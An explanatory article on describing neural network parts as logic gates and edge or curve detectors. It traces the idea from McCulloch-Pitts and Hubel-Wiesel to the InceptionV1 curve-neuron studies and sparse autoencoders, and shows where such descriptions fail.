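# Describing neural networks as logic gates and edge detectors, and where the descriptions fail

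## What it means to call part of a network a gate or a detector

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many multiplications and additions. The inputs might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the outputs might be scores for a thousand kinds of object. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of multipliers until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write down how the finished network works.

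When researchers look inside a neural network and find a part that behaves in a familiar way, they give it a familiar name, such as "edge detector" or "AND gate". The name is a description of what the part computes, in terms of a gate, detector or algorithm that people already understand. Descriptions are useful for prediction. For example, anyone who knows what an AND gate is can work out what the part should do on an input nobody has tried yet. But the network itself contains only weights and sums, and the prediction is good only as long as the sums behave like the gate.

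Both names are older than today's networks. Gates came into the subject from logic in 1943, and edge detectors came from experiments on cats around 1960. The people who introduced the names were fairly careful about when they applied.

### Neurons, layers and attention heads

The basic unit of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The function's output is called the neuron's activation. Stanford's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum before the nonlinear function is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87.

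A common choice for that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. With ReLU, the activation in the example is 0.87. Changing the bias to −0.5 lowers the sum to −0.13, so the activation becomes 0. Neurons that receive the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

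Language models use a design called the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, defines the parts precisely. Each layer has two steps. First, attention heads copy information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" computed at every other, turns the match scores into weights, and returns a weighted sum of the "values" at those positions. Then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. It takes weighted sums, applies ReLU or a similar but smoother function, and takes weighted sums again. The layer adds the result of each step to the list of numbers already there.

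### Logic from units that fire or stay silent

Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, Walter Pitts a largely self-taught logician. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, set out to treat the activity of nerve cells with the logic of true and false statements. They made five assumptions about a nerve cell:

- It either fires or does not.
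- It fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active within a short window.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the connection between cells.
- Any active inhibitory connection prevents firing altogether.
- The wiring never changes.

Under these assumptions the firing of a cell amounts to a statement about which other cells fired one step earlier.

An AND gate is on only when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate is on when at least one is. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) restates McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 unit in modern notation and shows that, with two excitatory inputs, a threshold of two gives AND and a threshold of one gives OR. NOT is harder because a silent input cannot make anything fire. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net without loops can realise a logical expression only if the expression is false when all its elementary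 parts are false, which rules out NOT by itself. They built "a and not b" instead, with b on an inhibitory connection. Dehghani gets NOT by itself by adding a source that fires at every step and letting the input block it.

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is on when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. Suppose the unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. It fires on (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ, and it stays off on (0, 0) only if θ is above zero. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires on (1, 1), where XOR is off. Two layers of units can compute XOR if the first computes "a or b" and "a and b", and the second fires when "a or b" is on and "a and b" is off.

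McCulloch and Pitts also used their method to explain a real illusion. A cold object that touches the skin only briefly feels hot, while one that touches it for longer feels only cold. In the net they built to reproduce this, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They added that different assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets that also reproduce the illusion, and that infinitely many differently wired nets realise any given expression. Near the end of the paper they concluded that inference from behaviour to the net behind it "is not unique".

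The gates in a McCulloch-Pitts net are exact because of the assumption that each cell either fires or does not, so a gate receives only 1s and 0s. Neurons in modern networks can receive other values, such as 2, 0.5 or −1.

### The same gates in ReLU arithmetic

ReLU neurons can compute the same gates on the same inputs. Writing x and y for the two inputs:

- AND is ReLU(x + y − 1).
- OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).
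- XOR is ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1).

When x and y are each 0 or 1, all three are exactly right. At (1, 1), for instance, AND gives ReLU(1) = 1, OR gives 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, and XOR gives 2 − 2 = 0. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) chains ReLU gates into circuits that add binary numbers. From these and other hand-set parts, Bates builds networks that carry out any chosen Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, without training. The gate constructions keep every intermediate value at 0 or 1, so each gate's output is a valid input for the next.

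No designer keeps a trained network's values at 0 or 1, so the lower rows of this table show the three formulas applied to other numbers.

| Inputs (x, y) | x + y | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

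At (2, 0) the AND gate returns 1 although its second input is off. At (−1, 1) the OR gate returns 0 although one input is fully on. At (0.5, 0.5) the XOR gate returns 1 although its inputs are equal. All three errors occur because the formulas depend on x and y only through their sum. When both inputs are 0 or 1, the sum counts how many are on. With other values it does not, so (2, 0) gives the same output as (1, 1). The gate descriptions are therefore exact only for the inputs on which the gates were defined. A description's input range is the set of inputs or activation values over which it holds, or over which someone has tested it.

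How likely such values are depends on where the inputs come from. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so an OR gate fed by two ReLU neurons never receives (−1, 1). But a ReLU neuron can output 2, and the running list of numbers in a transformer can hold values of either sign. The likelihood also depends on how true and false are coded. Yang and colleagues include −1 for false and +1 for true in their list of codings. Under that coding, (−1, 1) is an ordinary input meaning "false, true", and the OR formula above gives the wrong answer for it.

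The word "AND" also does not specify what a component does with inputs other than zeros and ones. Yang and colleagues point out that the smaller of two numbers, min(x, y), also computes AND on zeros and ones, and a ReLU network can calculate it as x − ReLU(x − y). At (2, 0) this version returns 0, while ReLU(x + y − 1) returns 1. For XOR, their general recipe for turning a truth table into a network gives ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is the distance between the two inputs. It agrees with the XOR formula above on all four pairs of zeros and ones, but at (0.5, 0.5) it returns 0 instead of 1. A researcher who had tested a component only on zeros and ones could truthfully call it an XOR gate in either case, and nobody could tell from the name which formula it computed.

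No ReLU formula can switch between 0 and 1 without giving values in between for some inputs, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The same limit applies to a simpler task in the *Cookbook*, deciding whether a number is above zero. The recipe returns 0 for inputs at or below zero, 1 for inputs at or above a small tolerance, and a fraction for inputs between the two. With a tolerance of 0.1, an input of 0.05 gives 0.5. Yang and colleagues shade that range grey in their plots and mark its inputs as ones "to be avoided".

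### From a cat's visual cortex to a grid of weights

The idea of an edge detector comes from recordings of living brains. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel lowered fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and listened to single cells over a loudspeaker while shining patterns of light into the cats' eyes. Round spots, which had worked well on cells in the retina, drew little response from these cells. Then in 1958, hours into a recording, they slid a black dot into the instrument, and *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that the cell "went off like a machine gun".

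In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied 45 cells in detail, for two to nine hours each. They moved a small spot of light around and mapped where it raised the cell's firing (excitatory areas) and where it lowered it (inhibitory areas). This map is the cell's receptive field. In many cells the excitatory and inhibitory areas were long, narrow and side by side. One cell fired strongly at a vertical slit of light but not at all at a horizontal one. The vertical slit fitted inside the excitatory strip, while the horizontal slit also covered parts of the inhibitory areas on both sides, so the effects cancelled.

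Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from 303 cells. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they called 233 of these "simple", meaning in part that a cell's responses to shapes not used in mapping its receptive field could be predicted from the map, at least qualitatively. Seventeen of the simple cells had just two regions, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The best stationary stimulus for these cells was a bright area next to a dark one, with the dividing line exactly over the boundary between the regions. Hubel and Wiesel called this stimulus an "edge". The name has since been applied to the cells themselves, which Scientific American's *Monday Pets*, for example, calls edge detectors.

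The other 70 cells were "complex". Hubel and Wiesel counted 14 of them that also responded to edges, but maps drawn with small spots failed to predict how the complex cells would respond, and often no map could be drawn. They listed 117 of the simple cells in a separate row of their table because they had studied these mainly with moving stimuli and were less certain of their regions. They wrote that some of these might have proved complex on further study. So Hubel and Wiesel tested the original edge-sensitive cells by predicting their responses to new stimuli, and recorded which cells had passed.

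Neuroscientists often model a simple cell's receptive field as a linear filter, as *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* explains, and the same object is the basic part of a convolutional neural network, the kind long used for images. A convolution filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then does the same at every other position in the image with the same weights. The textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives as an example the Sobel-Feldman filter, which engineers designed by hand in the days before networks learned their filters from data. One version looks for vertical edges:

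```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

On a 3-by-3 patch with a black (0) left column and two white (1) columns, the filter returns 4, because the right-hand column contributes 1 + 2 + 1 and the left-hand column contributes nothing. On an all-white patch, the positive and negative weights cancel and it returns 0. A horizontal edge, with a black top row and two white rows below it, also gives 0. A vertical edge with the bright side on the left gives −4, which a ReLU turns into 0. These outputs fit the name "vertical edge detector" very well.

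Other patches fit the description less well. A smooth gradient, with columns at 0, 0.5 and 1, contains no edge, but the filter returns 4, the same as for the sharp edge. A single white pixel in the middle of the right-hand column, with everything else black, gives 2, the same as a real vertical edge at half the contrast. The filter computes a weighted difference between right and left. "Edge" is a good name for what makes that difference large in most photographs, but it fits less well the more often smooth gradients and isolated dots appear in the images.

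### Features, circuits and universality

Filters in the first layer of an image network look so much like edge detectors that hardly anyone disputes the label. Researchers disagree more about whether the thousands of neurons in later layers also have functions that people can understand. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that they mostly do, based on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative and modelled on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong.

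Olah and colleagues began by claiming that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction tracks, where a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Early layers have edge and curve detectors, and later ones have detectors for wheels and floppy ears. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers doubted this, and that part of the trouble was vocabulary, since people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The two respond alike to ordinary photographs, so telling them apart takes an unusual picture, such as one of a dog-shaped object without fur.

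The second claim Olah and colleagues make is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out one task. For example, over several layers InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dogs' heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway has negative weights onto the other. Later neurons then respond to a head facing either way. In terms of logic gates, this last step is an OR, and Olah and colleagues also saw some resemblance to XOR because the pathways suppress each other. They mentioned more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so the circuit diagram leaves out part of what the network does. They also reported finding other circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features.

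The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. It had the weakest evidence of the three. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several image networks, but Olah and colleagues themselves called the evidence anecdotal. If universality holds, researchers can use a description of one network as a good first guess about the next, instead of starting again with each model.

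"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, but not because of anything these have in common. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. When one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, so we can't read a gate diagram directly from it.

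*Zoom In* made the programme testable by proposing that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Researchers now rely mostly on changing activations, which is easier to do one input at a time.

### Ways of testing a description

The XOR formula is small enough that we can try the main tests on it by hand. As a network, it has two hidden neurons, A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output A − 2B. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

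Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. The result can vary with the replacement, so the two have to be read together. Setting B to zero makes the four outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last has changed, which suggests that B cancels the output when both inputs are on. Replacing B with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, makes the outputs −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so all four change. Part of this damage occurs because B is always 0 or 1 on these inputs, and the rest of the network never normally receives 0.25 from it.

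An interchange intervention is more demanding, because it tests what a component represents as well as whether it matters. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a component's activation with the value recorded on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. Suppose the description is that A is an OR gate, B is an AND gate, and the output is "A and not B". This description gets all four outputs right. Now run the network on (1, 1), but replace the value of B with its value on (1, 0), which is 0. With OR on and AND off, the description predicts an output of 1, but the network returns 2. A is not an OR gate, because it counts the inputs that are on, and its activation on (1, 1) is 2. The description "A counts, B is AND, and the output is the count minus twice B" correctly predicts the 2. However, if all that matters is whether the output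 is above 0.5, the OR description passes this swap and every other swap among the four inputs. Whether it passes therefore depends on how closely the researcher requires the outputs to match.

Faithfulness is how closely a description or circuit matches what the full network does. A researcher might propose that A alone is the circuit for XOR and leave B out. On the four inputs, A alone gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it matches the full network on three of the four, or 75%. If (1, 1) makes up only 1% of a test set, the same circuit scores 99%. A faithfulness score depends on the inputs tested, and a high score can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of input.

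Inputs are out of distribution when they are unlike the ones a network was trained on, or unlike the ones a description was derived from. Pencil sketches are out of distribution for an image classifier trained only on photographs. A description may be derived from a much narrower range of inputs than the network was trained on. For example, someone who examined InceptionV1's polysemantic neuron using only pictures of cats would reasonably call it a cat detector, but the neuron also responds to the fronts of cars. Photographs of cars are out of distribution for that description, even though the network was trained on many of them.

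## Edge and curve detectors in an image classifier

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably the most closely studied neurons in any image classifier. Each one fires when a curved line or boundary, such as the rim of a wheel, crosses its part of the image at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues picked them because they fall between the undisputed edge detectors and the disputed detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they need. And the neurons are only a few layers above the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back to the image.

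Most of the work concerns ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The name 3b:379 refers to neuron 379 in this layer. The network applies each neuron at every position in the image, as with the Sobel filter, so one neuron produces a grid of activations.

Olah's team expected to need a week for these neurons and spent months on them. It split the label "curve detector" into four claims:

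- The curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- The neuron has no second, unrelated function.
- Together, the neurons cover every orientation.

The third claim is the hardest to establish, because it concerns every image that does not contain a curve.

### Seven kinds of evidence

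Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

1. **Feature visualisation.** A program adjusts the pixels of an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a picture of curves.
2. **Dataset examples.** The neuron's strongest responses to ImageNet, the photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained, are to curves at the expected orientation. Moderate responses are to less perfect or slightly rotated curves.
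3. **Synthetic examples.** The neuron fires for drawn curves near the expected orientation, and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** As researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
5. **Implementation.** The weights leading into the neuron form a recognisable method for finding curves.
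6. **Use.** The later neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. **Handwritten circuits.** Researchers who set all the weights by hand, using the same method, get neurons that behave much like the trained ones.

The arguments compensate for each other's weaknesses. Feature visualisation finds only the inputs that excite a neuron most, so it can miss an unrelated kind of image that excites the neuron weakly. Photographs can mislead because they contain other things besides the feature the neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 3b:379 show clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. The neuron also responds to drawn curves with no clocks in them, which rules that out.

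Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire. They did not rule out that a second kind of stimulus also activates the neurons, but argued that it would have to be rare or have a weaker effect.

### How the weights assemble a curve

Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of these early detectors to each full curve detector in 3b, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects. The weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the arc, that a small piece of curve runs in the right direction.

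Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later neuron. When two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side of the arc where the two curves line up better. The whole pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next, so anyone who understands one of the ten understands most of how the others work. Earlier layers follow the same scheme, with oriented edge filters feeding simple line detectors, which feed the later line detectors and early curve detectors.

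A weighted sum can be large even when parts of the curve are missing. Suppose a made-up curve neuron has five positions along its arc, with a weight of 1 at each and a bias of −2. If the early detectors output 1 at all five positions, the activation is 5 − 2 = 3. A flatter curve that matches three positions gives 1, and a straight line that matches two gives 0, which is reasonable for a curve detector. But if the early detectors output 2.5 at just two positions, the sum is 5 again and the neuron fires as strongly as it does for a complete curve. Real curve neurons have many more inputs, some of them inhibitory, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

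The handwritten circuit tests whether the scheme is complete enough to work. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that built up to curve detectors by filling in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. The resulting artificial network has around 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares its curve neurons with those in the trained network on drawn curves. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations but were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture, so the handwritten scheme explains the response to shape better than it explains this tolerance.

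This is strong evidence that lines and early curves are enough to build a curve detector, but weaker evidence that the trained neurons do nothing else. The trained neurons also have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand, and drawn curves on plain backgrounds may give those weights little input. The 5-by-5 grids are also slightly simplified, because each combines two successive convolutions and ignores the ReLU between them.

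Olah also reports a test in which the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck from the trained network's circuit for left-facing and right-facing heads. The network then misclassified animals facing right, as the description predicts.

### Neuron 3b:379 on ordinary photographs

Studying the curve detector 3b:379 over its whole range of activations shows how it behaves beyond the images that activate it most strongly. It fires in about 11% of cases. Before the ReLU, its weighted sum averages about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. When it does fire, strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

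The team drew random images from each part of the range and found a gradual change:

| Weighted sum before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arc, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

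Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations. An equal number of images came from each 100-unit band of activation, and Cammarata sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, with the highest activations for images labelled as curves.

Sampling equally from each activation band makes strong activations look much more common than they are. Weighting the bands by how often each occurs made strong activations too rare to see on the graph. Most images labelled as curves then fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, so it appeared to miss most curves.

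Some of this could come from labelling errors. Suppose only one image in 1,000 shows a curve, and the neuron fires strongly on that image alone. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other 999 as curves, the neuron appears to have missed about ten curves out of eleven, although it missed none. The team thought that labelling errors and the rarity of curves explained at least part of the result. It did not publish an estimate of the share of curves that the neuron detects, because labelling errors would dominate the figure. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a curve is present when the neuron fires strongly than that the neuron fires whenever a curve is present.

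The team also weighted activations by both size and frequency. On this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in 100 images counts as much as an activation of 50 that occurs ten times. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

To support this, the team made pictures showing how neurons in 3a had contributed to 3b:379 firing on particular images. Many revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The team suggested that in such cases the neuron was better than a person at finding curves. That may be true, but the pictures are not an independent check, because the neuron's main inputs are line and early curve detectors. A picture of what excited it will therefore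 tend to contain lines and curves, whatever is in the photograph. A better test would have been to have a second person label enlarged photographs.

The importance of weak activations depends on how the rest of the network uses them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, another image classifier. They set the activation of one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

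Weak activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One neuron near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector. The study of 3b:379 guards against this mistake by sampling the whole range of activations, and it found no common second subject. But the hand labelling covered only one of the ten neurons.

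### Drawn curves, and how fragile the response is

Clear curves at a known angle are rare in photographs, so the team drew its own. It varied orientation and curvature in small steps and recorded each neuron's activation. The best drawings raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference. Each neuron's response had a single peak around its own orientation, and as it fell, the response of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

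A response of 24 standard deviations is far outside the neuron's normal range, like activations that researchers scale up artificially. It shows that the neuron responds to curves, but it shows little about what later layers do with a value they almost never receive.

The team also drew angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. An angle excited a curve neuron when one side ran along the direction of the neuron's curve, and excited it most when both sides fitted as closely as possible. Rounding off the corner raised the response further. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. Given its weights, one would expect these responses from a neuron that adds up evidence along an arc. Some of its weak responses to lines and corners are therefore part of how it detects curves, and need not indicate a second function.

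The same drawings produced the clearest evidence that the neurons don't measure orientation and curvature cleanly. The plots contained thin streaks where a barely perceptible change in the drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations, whereas a clean measurement would have changed only slightly. The team called curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and saw the same problem in edge-like neurons as early as the second layer. It had varied only two properties of the drawings, and suspected that changing individual pixels freely would reveal worse cases.

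"Fires for curves near this angle" therefore describes the average response to many similar curves well, but doesn't reliably predict the response to any one of them. Testing more drawings would make the average more precise but could still miss an input between two drawings where the description fails. This is one reason for newer methods that certify a circuit over a whole region of inputs.

The name given to a neuron can also depend on the test images. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, and in the two layers before 3b, many of them also respond to a second range of angles on the opposite side of the circle. In 4a, the layer after 3b, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, oddly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs show that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the extra responses.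 A researcher who tested it only on drawn curves would consider it a faulty curve detector, when on photographs it is a fairly good detector of tilted circles. The team acknowledged that the choice between such names is partly subjective.

### Neurons with several meanings

Later layers contain many neurons that no single name fits. One is 4e:55, a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualisation produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

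The obvious logical description of neuron 4e:55 is "cat face OR car front OR cat leg". The neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing left or right is also an OR, but its output is much easier to use. Later neurons can use it directly to detect a dog's head, whereas they need other inputs to distinguish a cat from a car when 4e:55 fires. "OR" describes when each neuron fires, but not whether the alternatives are versions of the same thing.

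One example from Olah and colleagues looks more like an AND. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom. As with McCulloch and Pitts's units, the threshold determines whether the neuron computes an AND or an OR, so a diagram that shows only two positive connections is consistent with either. Testing the neuron on windows alone and on wheels alone would show which it computes.

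In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. This is an example of superposition. Olah and colleagues think it works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. The descriptions "dog detector" and "car detector" are therefore least reliable on photographs that contain both.

### Searching for the best logical formula

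Olah and colleagues found their gates by examining neurons and weights one at a time. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated a related task. Their method uses images in which people have marked where each concept appears. It searches for the combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matches where a neuron is active. A result might be "(cat OR car) AND white".

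The usual score is the overlap between the neuron and the formula: the number of pixels where both are on, divided by the number where at least one is on. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, illustrate the score with six pixels and three concepts, here called A, B and C:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overlap with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
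| Neuron | on | on | on | | | | |
| A | on | on | | | on | on | 2/5 |
| B | on | on | | on | | | 2/4 |
| C | on | | on | | on | on | 2/5 |

Suppose a search extends only the best formula found so far. It starts with B, and the best extension is "B AND A", which is on at pixels 1 and 2 and scores 2/3. Adding C in any way lowers the score, so the search stops there. But "(C AND NOT A) OR B" is on at pixels 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. The search never reaches it because the first step, "C AND NOT A", scores only 1/3. The two formulas describe the neuron differently, since A helps switch it on in the first but blocks one way of switching it on in the second.

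Practical searches keep several candidates at each step, but they can fail in the same way. La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted form, and compared its formulas with earlier ones. When the marked concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the earlier formulas were not the best available.

The method first turns the neuron's activations into on and off, often by counting only the top 0.5% as on, which discards the weaker activations that Oikarinen and Weng found to matter. Even the best formula describes where the neuron is active, not how the network computes the activation. If every white car in the photographs has visible wheels, "white AND car" and "white AND wheels" could score almost the same, and the neuron might use neither whiteness nor wheels.

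### What sparse autoencoders found

If the network spreads one feature over many neurons, a better approach may be to look for the directions that carry the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the layer, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few features describe any one input. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.

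Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers that Olah's team had studied. The ten curve neurons in layer 3b leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve neurons, and others that responded to curves in several of the gaps. The network represented those orientations with combinations of neurons that nobody had recognised.

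Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double feature grew weaker and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests that the double feature came from the autoencoder's settings, which influence the features a researcher sees. Gorton presented the work as a very early report of examples and did not attempt a systematic count.

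*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trained a related method on rotated copies of images and found that curve features in layer 3b repeat only after a full turn, while a line feature repeats after half a turn. This matches the shapes themselves, since a line looks the same after half a turn and a curve does not. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied layers 4a to 4e, where polysemantic neurons had hindered earlier work, and found features in 4b for animals facing left and animals facing right, both feeding a feature for animal faces in 4c. The arrangement resembles the OR that Olah and colleagues described for dogs' heads, although Bozoukov gives it as an example and does not measure how common it is.

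Curve features also appear in vision transformers, a different design of image model that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in the second layer of such a network that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together span all angles. This is better support for universality than the anecdotes available in 2020. The same study found a feature that responds to L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid. Calling it a "corner detector" would be misleading, because it misses many corners that are split between patches.

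The newest work raises doubts about whether separate curve detectors exist. The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so dividing it among ten neurons or twenty features may be arbitrary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that when a network represents a concept such as days of the week or years as a continuous shape, ordinary sparse autoencoders split the shape among many features that each respond to only a small part of it.

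Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied this idea to InceptionV1. Cammarata is one of the co-authors. Their autoencoder uses blocks of directions in place of single ones, so a block can represent both whether a curve is present and how it is oriented. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues broke down into waves:

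- A wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variance. It gives the curve's direction.
- A wave that repeats twice per turn accounts for 18%. It is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy.
- A wave that repeats three times per turn accounts for 12%.

Together these make up 89%. On this account, each curve neuron responds to one section of a single loop. The second wave also explains why some neurons, which had looked like imperfect curve detectors, respond to two opposite orientations.

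Fel and colleagues call the individual neurons and features "a fractured view" of the loop. This does not make the older descriptions false, since 3b:379 still fires for curves near its own angle and later neurons receive its output through their weights. The loop describes the group better because it also accounts for neurons between the ten original orientations. However, the evidence for it comes from drawn curves, and Fel and colleagues treat the underlying model of activations as a hypothesis. Because enough waves can describe any response to rotation, they also compared their result with a random baseline, and the concentration in the first three waves differed greatly from the baseline's.

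### Edge detectors in the brain, tested on natural images

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for longer. Since Hubel and Wiesel, they have often studied the primary visual cortex (V1) with simple stimuli such as gratings (parallel light and dark stripes). Gratings, like the drawn curves used to test InceptionV1, are easy to vary in a controlled way. The models from this work describe V1 cells as edge detectors or similar filters. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, write that these models work reasonably well for gratings but fail on natural images.

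A cell's response to the same image varies, which complicates measuring the failure. Researchers therefore show images repeatedly, estimate how much of the variation in the cell's responses is due to the image, and calculate what fraction of that part a model predicts, so a perfect model would score 1.

The linear-nonlinear model is a useful test case. It applies one filter to the image and passes the result through a fixed function, much like a single artificial neuron. An edge detector is a special case of this model. Because the general model can use whichever filter fits the cell best, a model restricted to edge filters should fit no better.

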